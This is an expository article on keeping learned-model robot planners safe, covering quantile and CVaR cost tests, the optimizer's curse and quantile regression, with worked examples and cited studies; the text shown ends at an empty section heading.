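# Using the upper quantile of a learned cost model to keep planned trajectories safe

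## The safety test and the terms it uses

A robot with a model-based controller simulates actions before choosing them. The controller takes the robot's current state (its position, its speed and the obstacles its sensors detect), proposes many candidate action sequences, predicts where each would lead, scores the predictions and acts on the best. When engineers cannot write down the physics, or the exact boundary between safe and unsafe, they fit the predicting functions to recorded experience. These learned functions make errors, and an error about a collision can send the robot into a wall. The upper-quantile test is one way to guard against such errors. For each candidate, the controller computes a spread of predicted safety costs rather than a single figure, and rejects the candidate if a value near the top of that spread exceeds a fixed limit.

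### Planning by simulation

The predictions come from two learned functions, a dynamics model and a cost model. The dynamics model takes a state and an action and returns the next state. Repeatedly feeding its output back in with the next action produces a simulated trajectory. The cost model takes the states and actions along that trajectory and returns how much they violate the safety constraint. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Robust Cross-Entropy Method*, had to learn both because their simulated robot received only sensor readings and a signal of 0 for safe or 1 for unsafe. They used neural networks for the dynamics and a classifier built from decision trees for the cost. Unsafe examples are rare, so a classifier that labels every state safe can still have high accuracy. Liu and colleagues therefore stored safe and unsafe data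 separately and capped the ratio of one to the other in training.

The planner searches over action sequences and uses these models to score them. The default in *Learning from World Feedback* (2026) is a small planner that draws 50 candidate sequences of ten steps each and returns only the first action of the best-scoring one. The robot takes that action, observes where it has ended up, and plans again. Engineers call this loop model predictive control. It suits imperfect models because new observations replace the predictions about the tenth step long before the robot reaches it.

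However, replanning offers no protection once sensing, computing or moving takes longer than the time left to intervene, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey, *Towards Safe World Models*. The planner in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) needed 0.4 to 0.7 seconds of computing per step at its shortest horizon.

In *SAFER*, Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026) use the same loop for simulated driving. Their planner uses a world model, a learned dynamics model that usually also predicts other quantities, such as reward. It scores each candidate by its predicted return (the reward summed over time) minus a bounded penalty for the predicted probability of a collision, then executes the first action of the highest-scoring candidate. The researchers also note that a planner that picks the highest predicted value tends to select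 candidates whose value the model overestimates, which makes prediction errors more dangerous in planning than their average size suggests.

### Reward, safety cost and the cost limit

Reward is a number that measures progress on the task, such as distance covered, parcels delivered or time saved. Safety cost is a separate number that measures only how much a step or a trajectory violates the safety constraint. Control engineers often use "cost" more broadly, for anything a planner minimises. The planner in *Learning from World Feedback*, for example, adds distance to the goal, control effort and a weighted risk term into one cost.

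The safety cost is kept separate from the reward so that the planner can't trade one for the other. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a collision with a penalty of −100 in the reward. An agent may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the designer scaled the penalty badly. A shortcut worth 101 points is enough. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same objection to penalties in general, because the optimiser can trade a violation for gains on other objectives. The bounded penalty in *SAFER* has this weakness in principle, since a large enough return outweighs it. With a constraint on a separate safety cost, no amount of reward makes an over-limit trajectory acceptable, provided the cost prediction is right.

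For a trajectory τ of H steps, with reward $r_t$ and safety cost $c_t$ at step t, the totals are

$$R(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} r_t, \qquad C(\tau)=\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_t .$$

The cost limit $d$ is the largest acceptable total safety cost. If $c_t$ is 1 whenever the robot is too close to an obstacle and 0 otherwise, a limit of 25 allows 25 such steps per trajectory. Liu and colleagues point out that $d = 0$ means satisfying the constraint perfectly, which is the goal in most safety-critical applications.

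These pieces make up a constrained Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for safe reinforcement learning, which the textbook traces to work by Altman in 1999. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a rule for how states change, and rewards; the constrained version adds safety costs and a limit on them. The task is to find the policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total reward among all policies that meet the constraint

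$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[C(\tau)]\le d ,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_{\pi}$ stands for the average over the trajectories that π produces.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities*, explain that safe reinforcement learning is hard because of "tempting" policies, which earn more reward than the best safe policy. Without them, the designer could ignore the constraint and simply maximise reward.

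The constraint limits an expected value, which *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) illustrates with a chemical process that must stay below a maximum temperature. The safety cost is high whenever the next state is too hot, and the constraint keeps the expected total below a threshold over many episodes. It does not forbid any single overheating. With a threshold of d = 25, a controller that incurs a cost of 10 on nine runs and 150 on the tenth has an average of 24 and satisfies the constraint. Xu and colleagues also present a stricter constraint, which requires the cost at every state to stay under the threshold. That form suits a rule such as "never touch a person", while a limit on the total suits exposure that builds up over a trip.

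A planner that judges one candidate at a time needs a version of the constraint that applies to single trajectories. The algorithm in *Conservative and Adaptive Penalty for Model-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses the usual form. It simulates a batch of action sequences, keeps those whose estimated safety cost is at most the limit, and among these prefers the ones with the highest reward. When the predicted cost is uncertain, which sequences it keeps depends on the single number used as the estimate.

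### Two reasons a prediction is uncertain

Outcome noise, called aleatoric uncertainty in the technical literature, is the variation that remains even with a perfect model. For example, a commuter who has driven the same road for ten years still cannot say whether tomorrow's trip will take 25 minutes or 35. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is doubt, caused by scarce data, about which model is right. A visitor who has never driven the road has this doubt too, because they don't know the usual trip time. A few weeks of driving would teach the visitor the usual time, but trips would still vary from day to day.

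One equation from *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains both:

$$x_{t+1}=f^*(x_t,a_t)+w_t .$$

Here $x_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the action, and $f^*$ is the true dynamics, which nobody knows exactly. Model uncertainty is doubt about $f^*$. The term $w_t$ is random disturbance, such as a gust of wind or a wheel slipping on gravel, and it produces outcome noise. Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* that with infinitely many observations, model uncertainty should vanish but the noise would remain. Wang and colleagues suggest that model uncertainty can justify gathering information or restricting where the robot operates, whereas noise may call for a robust controller no matter how much data is collected.

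With either source of uncertainty, the predicted cost of a trajectory is a distribution. Engineers commonly estimate model uncertainty by training an ensemble, which is several models for the same task, and measuring how much their predictions disagree.

### Two routes and the acceptance rule

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that has two routes to its goal. The quicker one might pass through flames, depending on how inaccurate the dynamics model is. In a similar, invented example, the cost limit is 25, and an ensemble of ten models predicts the total safety cost of a fast route and a slow route.

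| Route | Ten predicted costs, sorted | Mean | 90% quantile | CVaR, worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10, 12, 13, 14, 15, 16, 17, 19, 34, 40 | 19.0 | 34 | 37 |
| Slow | 17, 18, 19, 19, 20, 21, 21, 22, 23, 24 | 20.4 | 23 | 23.5 |

Both routes have a mean predicted cost under the limit. The fast route has the lower mean and also saves time, so a planner that tests the mean will take it, even though two of the ten models predict a cost well over the limit. The other eight predictions are low enough to bring the mean down. Majumdar and Pavone (2017), in *How Should a Robot Assess Risk?*, doubt that a passenger would happily board an autonomous car after being told that, on average, it doesn't crash.

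The upper quantile is the value that the cost stays at or below with a chosen high probability. That probability is the quantile level, written 1−α, so a level of 90% means α = 0.1. Formally,

$$Q_{1-\alpha}(C)=\min\{z : P(C\le z)\ge 1-\alpha\}.$$

With ten equally weighted predictions and a level of 90%, the quantile is the ninth smallest value. Some software interpolates between neighbouring values and would return 34.6 and 23.1 here, without changing the verdict. Finance calls the same quantity value at risk (VaR), and robotics papers often use that name. The subscripts can be confusing. Majumdar and Pavone write $\mathrm{VaR}_\alpha$ for the (1−α)-quantile, so a smaller subscript means more caution.

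The acceptance rule is then

$$\text{accept } \tau \text{ only if } Q_{1-\alpha}(C(\tau))\le d .$$

The fast route scores 34 and fails, while the slow route scores 23 and passes. The rule can also be written as $P(C(\tau)>d)\le\alpha$, which means the predicted probability of exceeding the limit $d$ must be no more than $\alpha$. Control engineers call this a chance constraint. For the fast route, the predicted probability is two in ten, but $\alpha$ is one in ten. That probability is the share of models that predict a cost over the limit, and nothing yet guarantees that the same share of real trips would exceed it.

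The level matters as much as the rule. At 80%, the fast route's score is its eighth-lowest prediction, 19, and it passes comfortably. The two bad predictions lie above the quantile, so their size doesn't affect the score, which would still be 19 if they were 34,000 and 40,000 instead of 34 and 40.

Majumdar and Pavone show this weakness with a small example. One controller has costs of 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. Another has costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion with the same probabilities. The 70% quantile is 2 for the first and 1.99 for the second, so a robot that ranks controllers by this quantile chooses the second, despite its 20% chance of a ten-billion cost.

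Conditional value at risk, CVaR, closes that gap by averaging over the tail. It is the mean cost over the worst α share of outcomes, and Akella, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-Aware Robotics*, define it by the formula

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C)=\inf_{z}\ \mathbb{E}\!\left[z+\frac{\max(0,\,C-z)}{\alpha}\right].$$

At α = 0.2, the CVaR of the fast route is the average of the worst fifth of its predictions, 34 and 40, which is 37. The formula gives the same result. With z set to the 80% quantile of 19, the two bad predictions exceed z by 15 and 21. Averaged over all ten models, the excess is 3.6. Dividing that by 0.2 gives 18, and adding z gives 37. The fast route therefore fails the CVaR test, although it passes the 80% quantile test. At the same α, CVaR is never below the quantile, as Akella and colleagues note, so a trajectory whose CVaR is within the limit also passes the quantile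 test.

Both measures are conservative, meaning they err towards overestimating safety cost. The most conservative test would use the largest conceivable cost. Majumdar and Pavone remark that a car whose goal is never to crash would never leave the garage. Milder caution can also lead to a worse choice. If the eight models with low predictions are right, the fast route would have had a safety cost of at most 19, and the robot has taken a slower route whose safety cost may well be higher.

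Sometimes no candidate passes. The controller then needs a fallback, which is an action or a simpler controller reserved for this case, such as braking to a stop. The planner in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* labelled steps as infeasible when it found no safe plan, but it had no fallback. Between a fifth and a quarter of test episodes ended in a violation, most of them after a plan that the model had flagged as unsafe.

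### Hazards missing from the safety cost

Suppose the slow route crosses a wet floor, and the safety cost counts only steps spent too close to an obstacle. All ten models may predict that cost exactly. The route scores 23, the planner accepts it, and the robot skids. Raising the quantile level to 99% does not help, because predictions of obstacle distance don't account for the water. More data of the same kind does not help either, because the log records a safety cost of zero for every earlier skid.

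Wang and colleagues distinguish specification errors from cost underestimation, which is the failure the quantile test addresses. A specification error leaves the hazard out of the reward, cost or constraint that the planner evaluates, whereas in cost underestimation the hazard is included but the predicted state or cost understates it. Their example of a specification error is a robot whose safety cost covers only collisions, which may leave out excessive force, spills, dropped objects and moving too close to people.

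After an accident, the logged safety cost helps distinguish wrong predictions from an incomplete specification. If trips on the slow route repeatedly log costs near 40 against a predicted quantile of 23, the predictions are wrong, and better models, more data or a more cautious quantile may help. A single overshoot is weak evidence, since about one trip in ten should exceed a correct 90% quantile. If the robot skids and the logged cost is 21, the prediction was fine but the specification was incomplete. Someone then has to add wet floors to the safety cost and relabel the old data before retraining. Engineers usually check a quantile by its coverage, the share of real outcomes that fall at or below it. Coverage cannot reveal an incomplete specification, because it can be exactly 90% even if the robot skids on every trip.

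## Why predicting the average cost lets unsafe trajectories through

A planner that compares the mean predicted cost with the limit will accept some unsafe trajectories, even if the safety cost counts every relevant hazard. The mean can be below the limit when a few possible outcomes are far above it. The cost model can also be wrong about situations missing from its data. And a search through hundreds of candidates tends to select those whose costs the model underestimates most, even if the model is right on average.

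### Averages hide rare large costs

A common way to train a cost model is to minimise the squared difference between its prediction m and the recorded cost C. The average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}[(C-m)^2]=\mathrm{Var}(C)+(\mathbb{E}[C]-m)^2 .$$

The variance does not depend on m, so the best m is the mean. Even a perfect model with unlimited data would output the average cost.

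Suppose a manoeuvre costs 10 on 93% of trips and 200 on the 7% that end in a collision. Its mean cost is 23.3, so a planner that limits the mean to 25 accepts a 7% chance of a collision. A planner that applies the same limit to the 95% quantile, which is 200 here, rejects the manoeuvre. It would still accept a manoeuvre that caused a collision on only 4% of trips, because the size of the costs above the quantile doesn't affect the quantile.

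In *C-MCTS*, Parthasarathy, Kontes and colleagues (2023) saw the gap between average and individual cost in a grid world where a simulated rover collects rocks. The rover can check a rock's quality with a noisy sensor at a cost of 1 per check, and the constraint caps the average total cost per episode. They ran Monte Carlo tree search, a planner that builds a tree of possible action sequences and explores the most promising branches. They gave it the ideal weight for trading cost against reward. Over 100 episodes, its average cost stayed close to the limit, but many individual episodes exceeded it.

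A rare collision has even less influence when it counts only as lost reward. Qu and colleagues point out that it then affects the predicted return through only one imagined step, which the planner discounts. They gave collisions a separate predictor and weighted each collision example 20 times as heavily in training. This weighting makes the predictor more sensitive, but its output can no longer be read as a probability, because a true risk of 1% comes out as about 17%.

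### Confident errors away from the data

A neural network returns a number for any input, even one very unlike its training data, and the number alone doesn't indicate that the input is unfamiliar. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (Lütjens, Everett and How, 2018) demonstrates this with a small collision predictor trained only with obstacles on the robot's right. With an obstacle on the left, the network predicted no collision for some headings that led straight into it.

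Their main experiment, an early test of whether model uncertainty helps a robot avoid pedestrians, took place in simulation. At each step the robot chose among 11 headings within 30 degrees of straight ahead. Five networks each made 20 predictions per heading, with different units randomly switched off each time, a technique known as Monte Carlo dropout. The controller took the heading with the lowest value of

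$$200\,\mathrm{Var}(p)+25\,\mathbb{E}(p)+2\,t_{\text{goal}},$$

where p is the predicted collision probability, the mean and variance run over the 100 predictions, and $t_{\text{goal}}$ is the estimated time to the goal. The baseline had the same design without the variance term, so it judged collisions by the mean alone. Both learned from clean observations of pedestrians who cooperate in avoiding collisions. The researchers then corrupted the observations in four ways.

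| Test condition | Uncertainty (summed variance) | Collisions compared with the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.363 | Similar |
| Added noise | 0.820 | Fewer |
| 20% of observations dropped | 1.93 | Similar |
| Velocity hidden | 1.37 | Fewer |
| Position hidden | 2.41 | Fewer |

Uncertainty rose in all four new conditions, but the extra caution didn't always prevent collisions. With dropped observations, uncertainty was second-highest and there were no fewer collisions than with the baseline, although the baseline took longer to reach the goal.

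More worryingly, the uncertainty did not rise significantly for pedestrians who did not cooperate. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that this behaviour may have been familiar to the networks, since cooperative pedestrians also walk in straight lines when far away, or that dropout is overconfident. If dropout was overconfident, a quantile computed from those 100 predictions would have missed the danger just as the mean did.

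Qu and colleagues explain that a collision predictor trained on driving logs can also wrongly learn that braking raises the risk, because drivers brake hard mostly when danger is near. A planner that relied on this predictor would avoid braking when it most needed to brake. To correct this, they penalise the predictor during training whenever adding some braking to a recorded action sequence raises the predicted risk.

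The members of an ensemble trained on the same logs could all learn the same error, and their predictions would then agree. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) gives a formula for panels of judges that holds for any average of equally correlated errors. If the errors have correlation ρ, averaging k of them helps only as much as averaging k/[1+(k−1)ρ] independent ones. At ρ = 0.9, twelve judges remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent judges would.

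Model errors can also accumulate over simulated trajectories, as Wang and colleagues note, because each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction and may lie further from the data.

### Where a learned cost model is too low

Errors that make a safe trajectory look dangerous reduce reward, while errors that make a dangerous one look safe cause violations. Parthasarathy and colleagues argue that a learned model will make both kinds. Their planner uses a safety critic, an ensemble that predicts the total future cost after an action, and prunes any branch whose cost so far plus predicted future cost exceeds the limit. They argue that in states where the choice of action decides whether the expected cost ends up above or below the limit, the critic's prediction for each action will be either too high or too low, except in trivial cases near the end of an episode. They attribute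 these errors to limited numerical precision and to the planner's simplified simulator, which can predict the wrong next states.

The argument shows only that the critic is never exactly right, which could also be true of a critic that always overestimated the cost. But training a model to match the average cost does not make it err only upwards.

Parthasarathy and colleagues expect training to remove the critic's dangerous errors. When the critic underestimates the cost of a branch, the planner follows that branch into a violation in an accurate simulator, and the next version of the critic learns from that trajectory. They sketch a proof that this process ends in a critic that keeps the average cost within the limit. However, training corrects the critic only in situations the planner visits, and only to the extent that the simulator matches reality. In their tests, agents were safer when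 the training simulator's error in modeling the rover's sensor was at most 11.7% than when it reached 32.5%.

Their planner also ignores the critic for any action on which the ensemble disagrees too much, so those predictions cannot prune a branch. When the threshold on the ensemble's standard deviation was a tight 0.1, the planner discarded most of the critic's predictions and its cost exceeded the limit. With a threshold of 0.5, it stayed within the limit. With an upper quantile, disagreement is instead a reason to reject a branch.

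### The optimizer's curse

A cost model that is too low as often as it is too high causes trouble when the planner uses its predictions to choose the trajectory, but not when the trajectory is chosen in advance. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who always picks the option with the best estimate should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if every estimate is unbiased.

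The proof is short. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, states it for values, and it works the same way for costs. Let $C_i$ be the true cost of candidate i and $\hat C_i$ its predicted cost, with the prediction right on average. Let s be the candidate with the lowest predicted cost, which the planner selects, and b the one with the lowest true cost. Then

$$C_s-\hat C_s\;\ge\;C_b-\hat C_s\;\ge\;C_b-\hat C_b .$$

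The left inequality holds because b has the lowest true cost, and the right one holds because s has the lowest predicted cost. The choice of b does not depend on the predictions, so its prediction error averages zero. The average of $C_s-\hat C_s$, the amount by which the planner underestimates the cost of the candidate it chose, is therefore at least zero. It equals zero only if prediction errors never change which candidate has the lowest predicted cost.

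For their driving planner, Qu and colleagues prove the stronger result that the average overestimate of the chosen candidate's score is at least as large as the average loss from not picking the best candidate. Even with unlimited samples, the planner would find the highest predicted score, but the model's error would remain.

Smith and Winkler's simplest example has three equally good options whose estimates have independent normal errors. The option with the highest estimate falls short of that estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. With ten options, the average shortfall is 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce it. For three options whose true values lie one standard deviation apart, the original paper reported a shortfall of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54.

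Good accuracy on recorded data does not protect against this either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) gives an example where an optimiser uses a model to choose a treatment strength between 0 and 1. The best strength is 0.8, with a true benefit of 100, but the optimiser chooses 1, where the model predicts a benefit of 90 and the actual benefit is zero. This can happen even when the model's average error on the historical data is arbitrarily small, because the optimiser moves to a region where the model is far less accurate.

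### Five hundred candidates, all over the limit

A planner with a safety test keeps the candidates that pass and chooses among them by reward, rather than taking the one with the lowest predicted cost. Candidates whose cost the model underestimates are still more likely to pass.

Suppose every candidate truly costs 30 and the limit is 25, so the right decision is to reject them all and use the fallback. The predictions are unbiased, with independent normal errors and a standard deviation of 5. A candidate passes the mean test if its error is −5 or lower, which has a probability of 16%. If the test adds a margin of k standard deviations to the mean, the chance that at least one of N candidates passes is

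$$1-\bigl[1-\Phi(-1-k)\bigr]^N ,$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For N = 500:

| Test | Highest predicted mean that passes | Chance for one candidate | Chance that at least one of 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 25 | 16% | Almost 100% |
| 95% quantile (k = 1.645) | 16.8 | 0.4% | 87% |
| 99% quantile (k = 2.33) | 13.4 | 0.04% | 20% |
| k = 2.71 | 11.4 | 0.01% | 5% |

About 79 candidates pass the mean test, and the model underestimates their costs by 7.6 on average. Using the 95% quantile cuts each candidate's chance of passing by a factor of almost 40, but trying 500 candidates largely cancels this gain. The quantile is calibrated for a candidate picked at random, whose true cost is at or below it 95% of the time, but it is no longer calibrated for the candidates that pass the quantile test, whose true costs are all above it.

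Holding the chance of a false acceptance to 5% requires a margin of about 2.7 standard deviations, roughly the 99.7% quantile. The required margin grows slowly with the number of candidates, reaching about 3.5 standard deviations for 12,000. The shape of the error distribution affects it far more. If the errors have the same standard deviation of 5 points but follow a Laplace distribution, which has fatter tails, the margin must be 5 standard deviations, or 25 points. The planner could then accept only candidates with a predicted mean cost of zero.

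A batch with no safe candidate is the worst case. Suppose instead that 250 of the 500 candidates have a true cost of 15 and the other 250 have a true cost of 30. On average, 244 safe and 40 unsafe candidates pass the mean test. If reward is unrelated to safety, the planner picks an unsafe one about 14% of the time. With the 95% quantile, 160 safe candidates and one unsafe one pass on average, and the chance of picking an unsafe one falls below 1%. But if the unsafe candidates are shortcuts with higher rewards, the planner takes one whenever any passes, which happens 64% of the time even with the 95% quantile. The 2.7 margin reduces that to about 2.5%, but it also rejects all but 60 of the safe candidates.

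### When the errors are correlated

Candidates in a real planner share a starting state, a cost model and often most of their actions, so their errors tend to be correlated. If every pair of errors in the all-unsafe batch has a correlation of 0.5, the chance that at least one of the 500 candidates passes the 95% quantile test falls from 87% to about 25%. At a correlation of 0.9, it is about 4%. With perfect correlation, all 500 candidates pass or fail together, so the chance is 0.4%, the same as for a single candidate.

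When errors are independent, a couple of unsafe candidates pass the safety test, but when all candidates share the same error, either none or all 500 pass, and comparing them can't reveal the mistake. Arbuzov points out that an error that shifts every score equally leaves the ranking unchanged but alters how many candidates meet a fixed threshold. A planner ranks candidates by reward but checks their predicted cost against a fixed limit, so a shared underestimate of cost can let unsafe candidates pass.

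Correlation between errors only partly reduces this problem in planners that search in rounds. The cross-entropy method samples action sequences, keeps the best ones and draws the next batch from around them. If neighbouring sequences share their errors, one underestimated cost can lead the method to draw the whole next batch from sequences whose costs are also underestimated.

### Imperfect signals in a working planner

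*Cross-Entropy Optimization with Prioritized Constraints* (Roldan Sanchez, de las Heras Molins and colleagues, 2026) tests how different errors affect such a planner. Its version of the method filters the sampled sequences through the constraints in order of priority. In the test, a simulated point robot had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving a square workspace. The paper compares six signals, with five random seeds each.

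| Constraint signal | Closest distance to the goal | Smallest clearance from the disk | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary cross-entropy method) | 0.21 | −0.85 | Arrived by crossing the disk |
| Exact distances | 0.23 | +0.67 | Arrived safely |
| Learned predictor | 0.23 | +0.68 | Arrived safely |
| Learned predictor, trained left of the disk only | 3.31 | +0.61 | Stalled |
| Exact distances plus random noise | 3.94 | +1.00 | Stalled |
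| Exact distances, wrong dynamics model | 0.23 | −0.27 | Arrived, with violations in 3 of 5 seeds |

The predictor with the shifted training data had to extrapolate to the goal region, and it erred towards caution. This was partly luck, since the network that Lütjens and colleagues trained on one side erred in the dangerous direction.

The planner stalled under random noise, although the optimizer's curse would suggest violations. It probably stalled because it judges a trajectory by its worst step. If the noise is independent at each of eight steps, the worst of the eight errors averages 1.4 standard deviations on the unsafe side, so every trajectory looks more dangerous than it is. A total safety cost adds up the steps instead, without this bias toward caution.

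The planner measured distances exactly, but its dynamics model was wrong, so it measured them from positions the robot would not occupy. The model had an 80% error in speed, and the robot clipped the disk when it followed an arc planned to go around it. A quantile that covers only errors in the cost model would not have caught this, because the cost model made no errors. The predicted spread has to include uncertainty about where the robot will be.

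Five seeds in one simple environment can't establish that cost errors generally lead to caution and dynamics errors lead to violations. Stalling was also safe only because this robot could stand still. In a related test, Roldan Sanchez and colleagues gave the robot momentum and placed the obstacle 1.6 units ahead. The robot avoided the obstacle at a starting speed of 1.4 but hit it at 2.0, where it needed 1.67 units to stop.

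## Estimating the quantile when outcomes are noisy

A cost model trained with squared error predicts the mean. The same network, trained on the same data with a different loss, predicts an upper quantile, which reflects the noise in outcomes. Roger Koenker and Gilbert Bassett introduced this method, quantile regression, in 1978.

### The check loss

Let C be a recorded cost, q the predicted quantile and 1−α the quantile level. The check loss, also known as the pinball loss, is

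$$L(C,q)=\begin{cases}(1-\alpha)\,(C-q) & \text{if } C>q,\\ \alpha\,(q-C) & \text{if } C\le q.\end{cases}$$

At the 95% level, α is 0.05. Suppose the network predicts 30. If the trajectory costs 20, the prediction is 10 too high and the loss is 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If it costs 40, the prediction is 10 too low and the loss is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. Predicting too low therefore adds 19 times as much loss as predicting too high by the same amount, and training raises q until about 19 out of 20 recorded costs lie below it.

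To see why the balance falls exactly at the quantile, raise q slightly. The loss shrinks at rate 1−α for every outcome above q and grows at rate α for every other outcome. The expected loss therefore changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dq}\,\mathbb{E}[L(C,q)]=\alpha P(C\le q)-(1-\alpha)P(C>q)=P(C\le q)-(1-\alpha).$$

The slope of the expected loss is negative while $q$ is too low and positive once it is too high, so the minimum lies where $P(C\le q)=1-\alpha$, which is the definition of the quantile. Fan, Agha-mohammadi and Theodorou (2020) use this argument in *Deep Learning Tubes for Tube MPC* to prove that a network minimising the loss gives an upper bound that holds with probability $1-\alpha$. The proof assumes independent samples from a single distribution and training that reaches the minimum.

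For the manoeuvre with a cost of 10 on 93% of trips and 200 on the other 7%, the slope of the loss at the 95% level is 0.93 − 0.95 = −0.02 between q = 10 and q = 200. The loss therefore falls until q reaches 200. If only 4% of trips ended in a collision, the slope would be 0.96 − 0.95 = +0.01 and the minimum would be at q = 10.

The loss has a corner at q = C. To make training more stable, many engineers round it off with a Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The quadratic zone has to be narrow compared with the costs. If it covered the whole range in this example, the minimum would move from 200 to about 122, and a planner with a limit of 150 would accept the manoeuvre.

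### Crossing quantiles and scarce tails

A network that predicts several quantiles can give a higher quantile a lower value, which is impossible in a real distribution. For example, it might predict a 90% quantile of 27 and a 95% quantile of 24. With a limit of 25, the trajectory would fail the test at the 90% level but pass the stricter test at the 95% level. Sorting the outputs restores the order but doesn't correct the error that put them out of order.

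*Learning Risk-aware Costmaps for Traversability in Challenging Environments* (Fan, Dey and colleagues, 2021) discourages quantile crossing during training. Its network takes the quantile level as an input, drawn at random for each example, and training adds a penalty wherever a higher level produces a lower prediction. The penalty fell almost to zero in the first pass through the data and did not noticeably interfere with fitting the quantiles.

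Lack of data is a harder problem. For N independent samples, the variance of an estimated quantile is approximately

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat q)\approx\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{N f(q)^2},$$

a standard result that Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025) use in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Here f(q) is the density of costs around the quantile. Few costs fall far out in the tail, so f(q) is small there, and the formula squares it. The table applies the formula to normally distributed costs and to exponentially distributed costs, which have a fatter tail.

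| Level | Costs above it in 1,000 trajectories | Data needed, normal costs | Data needed, exponential costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50 | 1× | 1× |
| 99% | 10 | 3× | 5× |
| 99.9% | 1 | 20× | 53× |

The last two columns give the amount of data needed to match the precision of the 95% estimate. These amounts also apply only if all the trajectories are alike. A real cost model's records are spread over many different situations, and most of those situations may have no example of a one-in-a-hundred outcome.

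### Learned tubes around a planned path

Quantile regression can supply the position margin that the robot with the wrong dynamics model needed in the tests by Roldan Sanchez and colleagues.

Fan and colleagues call this margin the tube width. Their planner chooses a path for a simplified model of the robot, and a tracking controller steers the real robot along it. At each step, the real state should lie within the tube width of the planned state with at least the chosen probability. Each recorded step provides one training example, which contains the distance between the real and planned states before and after the step. The network takes the earlier distance as the current width, along with the planned state, the planned control and the time. The check loss trains it to output a high quantile of the later distance.

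Applying the network repeatedly produces a tube along the plan, and the planner accepts a plan only if the entire tube stays inside the safe region. The chosen probability applies to each step separately, so the chance that a whole trajectory stays inside its tube can be much lower.

The researchers also want a wider tube now to mean a wider tube at the next step. Otherwise a new measurement could shrink the current tube, widen the later ones and turn an acceptable plan into an unacceptable one. They add a monotonicity loss,

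$$L_m=-\min\bigl(0,\ \mathrm{div}_\omega f_\omega\bigr),$$

where $f_\omega$ is the width network and the divergence adds up the slopes of each output width with respect to its own input width. The loss is positive only when that sum is negative. With several dimensions, one slope can be negative while the sum is positive, so a loss of zero doesn't strictly establish the property that their proof needs. In practice it hardly mattered. The loss fell to zero in the first pass through the data, and leaving it out made no noticeable difference.

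A common alternative is Gaussian moment matching, which treats the predicted state at each step as normally distributed and keeps only its mean and variance. Fan and colleagues compared it with learned quantiles on two one-dimensional systems. In the first, $\dot x=-x|x|$, distant states return quickly towards zero, and moment matching overestimated the spread. In the second, $\dot x=-\sin(4x)$, trajectories that start close together can settle at different resting points, and moment matching underestimated the spread, which is the dangerous error. The learned quantiles fitted both systems well.

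On a simulated vehicle with six state variables, a tube centred on the planned path was wide because it also had to cover the controller's systematic tracking error. Learning that error separately and centring the tube on the corrected path made the tube much narrower. The learned 95% bounds were slightly narrower than bounds calculated for the worst noise at every step because, as Fan and colleagues explain, the training data rarely contained such sequences of noise.

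They then applied the method with the corrected centre to a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables and four control inputs. Random disturbances acted on its rotation, and the planner used a far simpler model in which it could set the acceleration directly. The researchers plotted 90% tubes against 100 sampled error trajectories, over ten episodes of 200 steps each. They did not report a violation rate or test the method on a real quadrotor. The experiment is good evidence that the method runs on a complicated system, but it only weakly supports the claim that the bounds hold 90% of the time.

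### Terrain maps with a tail cost in every cell

For their costmap work, Fan and colleagues recorded laser scans while Spot, Boston Dynamics' legged robot, explored a disused subway station, an underground storage site and several caves. Their network turns a scan into a grid and predicts the quantile for each cell, along with the gap between the quantile and CVaR. The operator can choose a different level for each cell, such as a higher one close to the robot.

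The training costs came from an existing program that rates ground from 0 (safe) to 1 (lethal) based on slopes, steps and roughness. Its ratings vary with sensor noise, blocked views and errors in the robot's estimated position. The learned quantile therefore describes the variation in these ratings, and nobody compared it with how often the robot fell.

The data include one fall, in which Spot tripped over a row of cinder blocks 15 to 20 centimetres high. Raising the level from 10% to 90% increased the predicted CVaR much more at the blocks than in the surrounding area, so the network had identified an obstacle whose danger was uncertain.

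The researchers trained CVaR by minimising the absolute difference between the prediction and the costs above the quantile. This targets the median of those costs, but CVaR is their mean. If the costs above the quantile are 0.30, 0.31, 0.32, 0.33 and 1.00, the median is 0.32 and the mean is 0.45. Squared error would have targeted the mean. This flaw may partly explain why the maps left out sporadic artefacts in the ratings, which the researchers count as an advantage. The maps would also leave out a real hazard that appeared equally rarely.

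On held-out scans, the share of ratings at or below the predicted quantile stayed close to the chosen level. The network predicted both measures better than a model that assumed normally distributed costs, and it took 49 milliseconds per map, compared with 242 for the handcrafted program. But its CVaR predictions were worse at levels of 90% and 95%, which a safety test is most likely to use. There they explained little more than a constant would have. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the cost scale's maximum of 1, where many predictions at high levels end up.

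### Critics that predict a distribution

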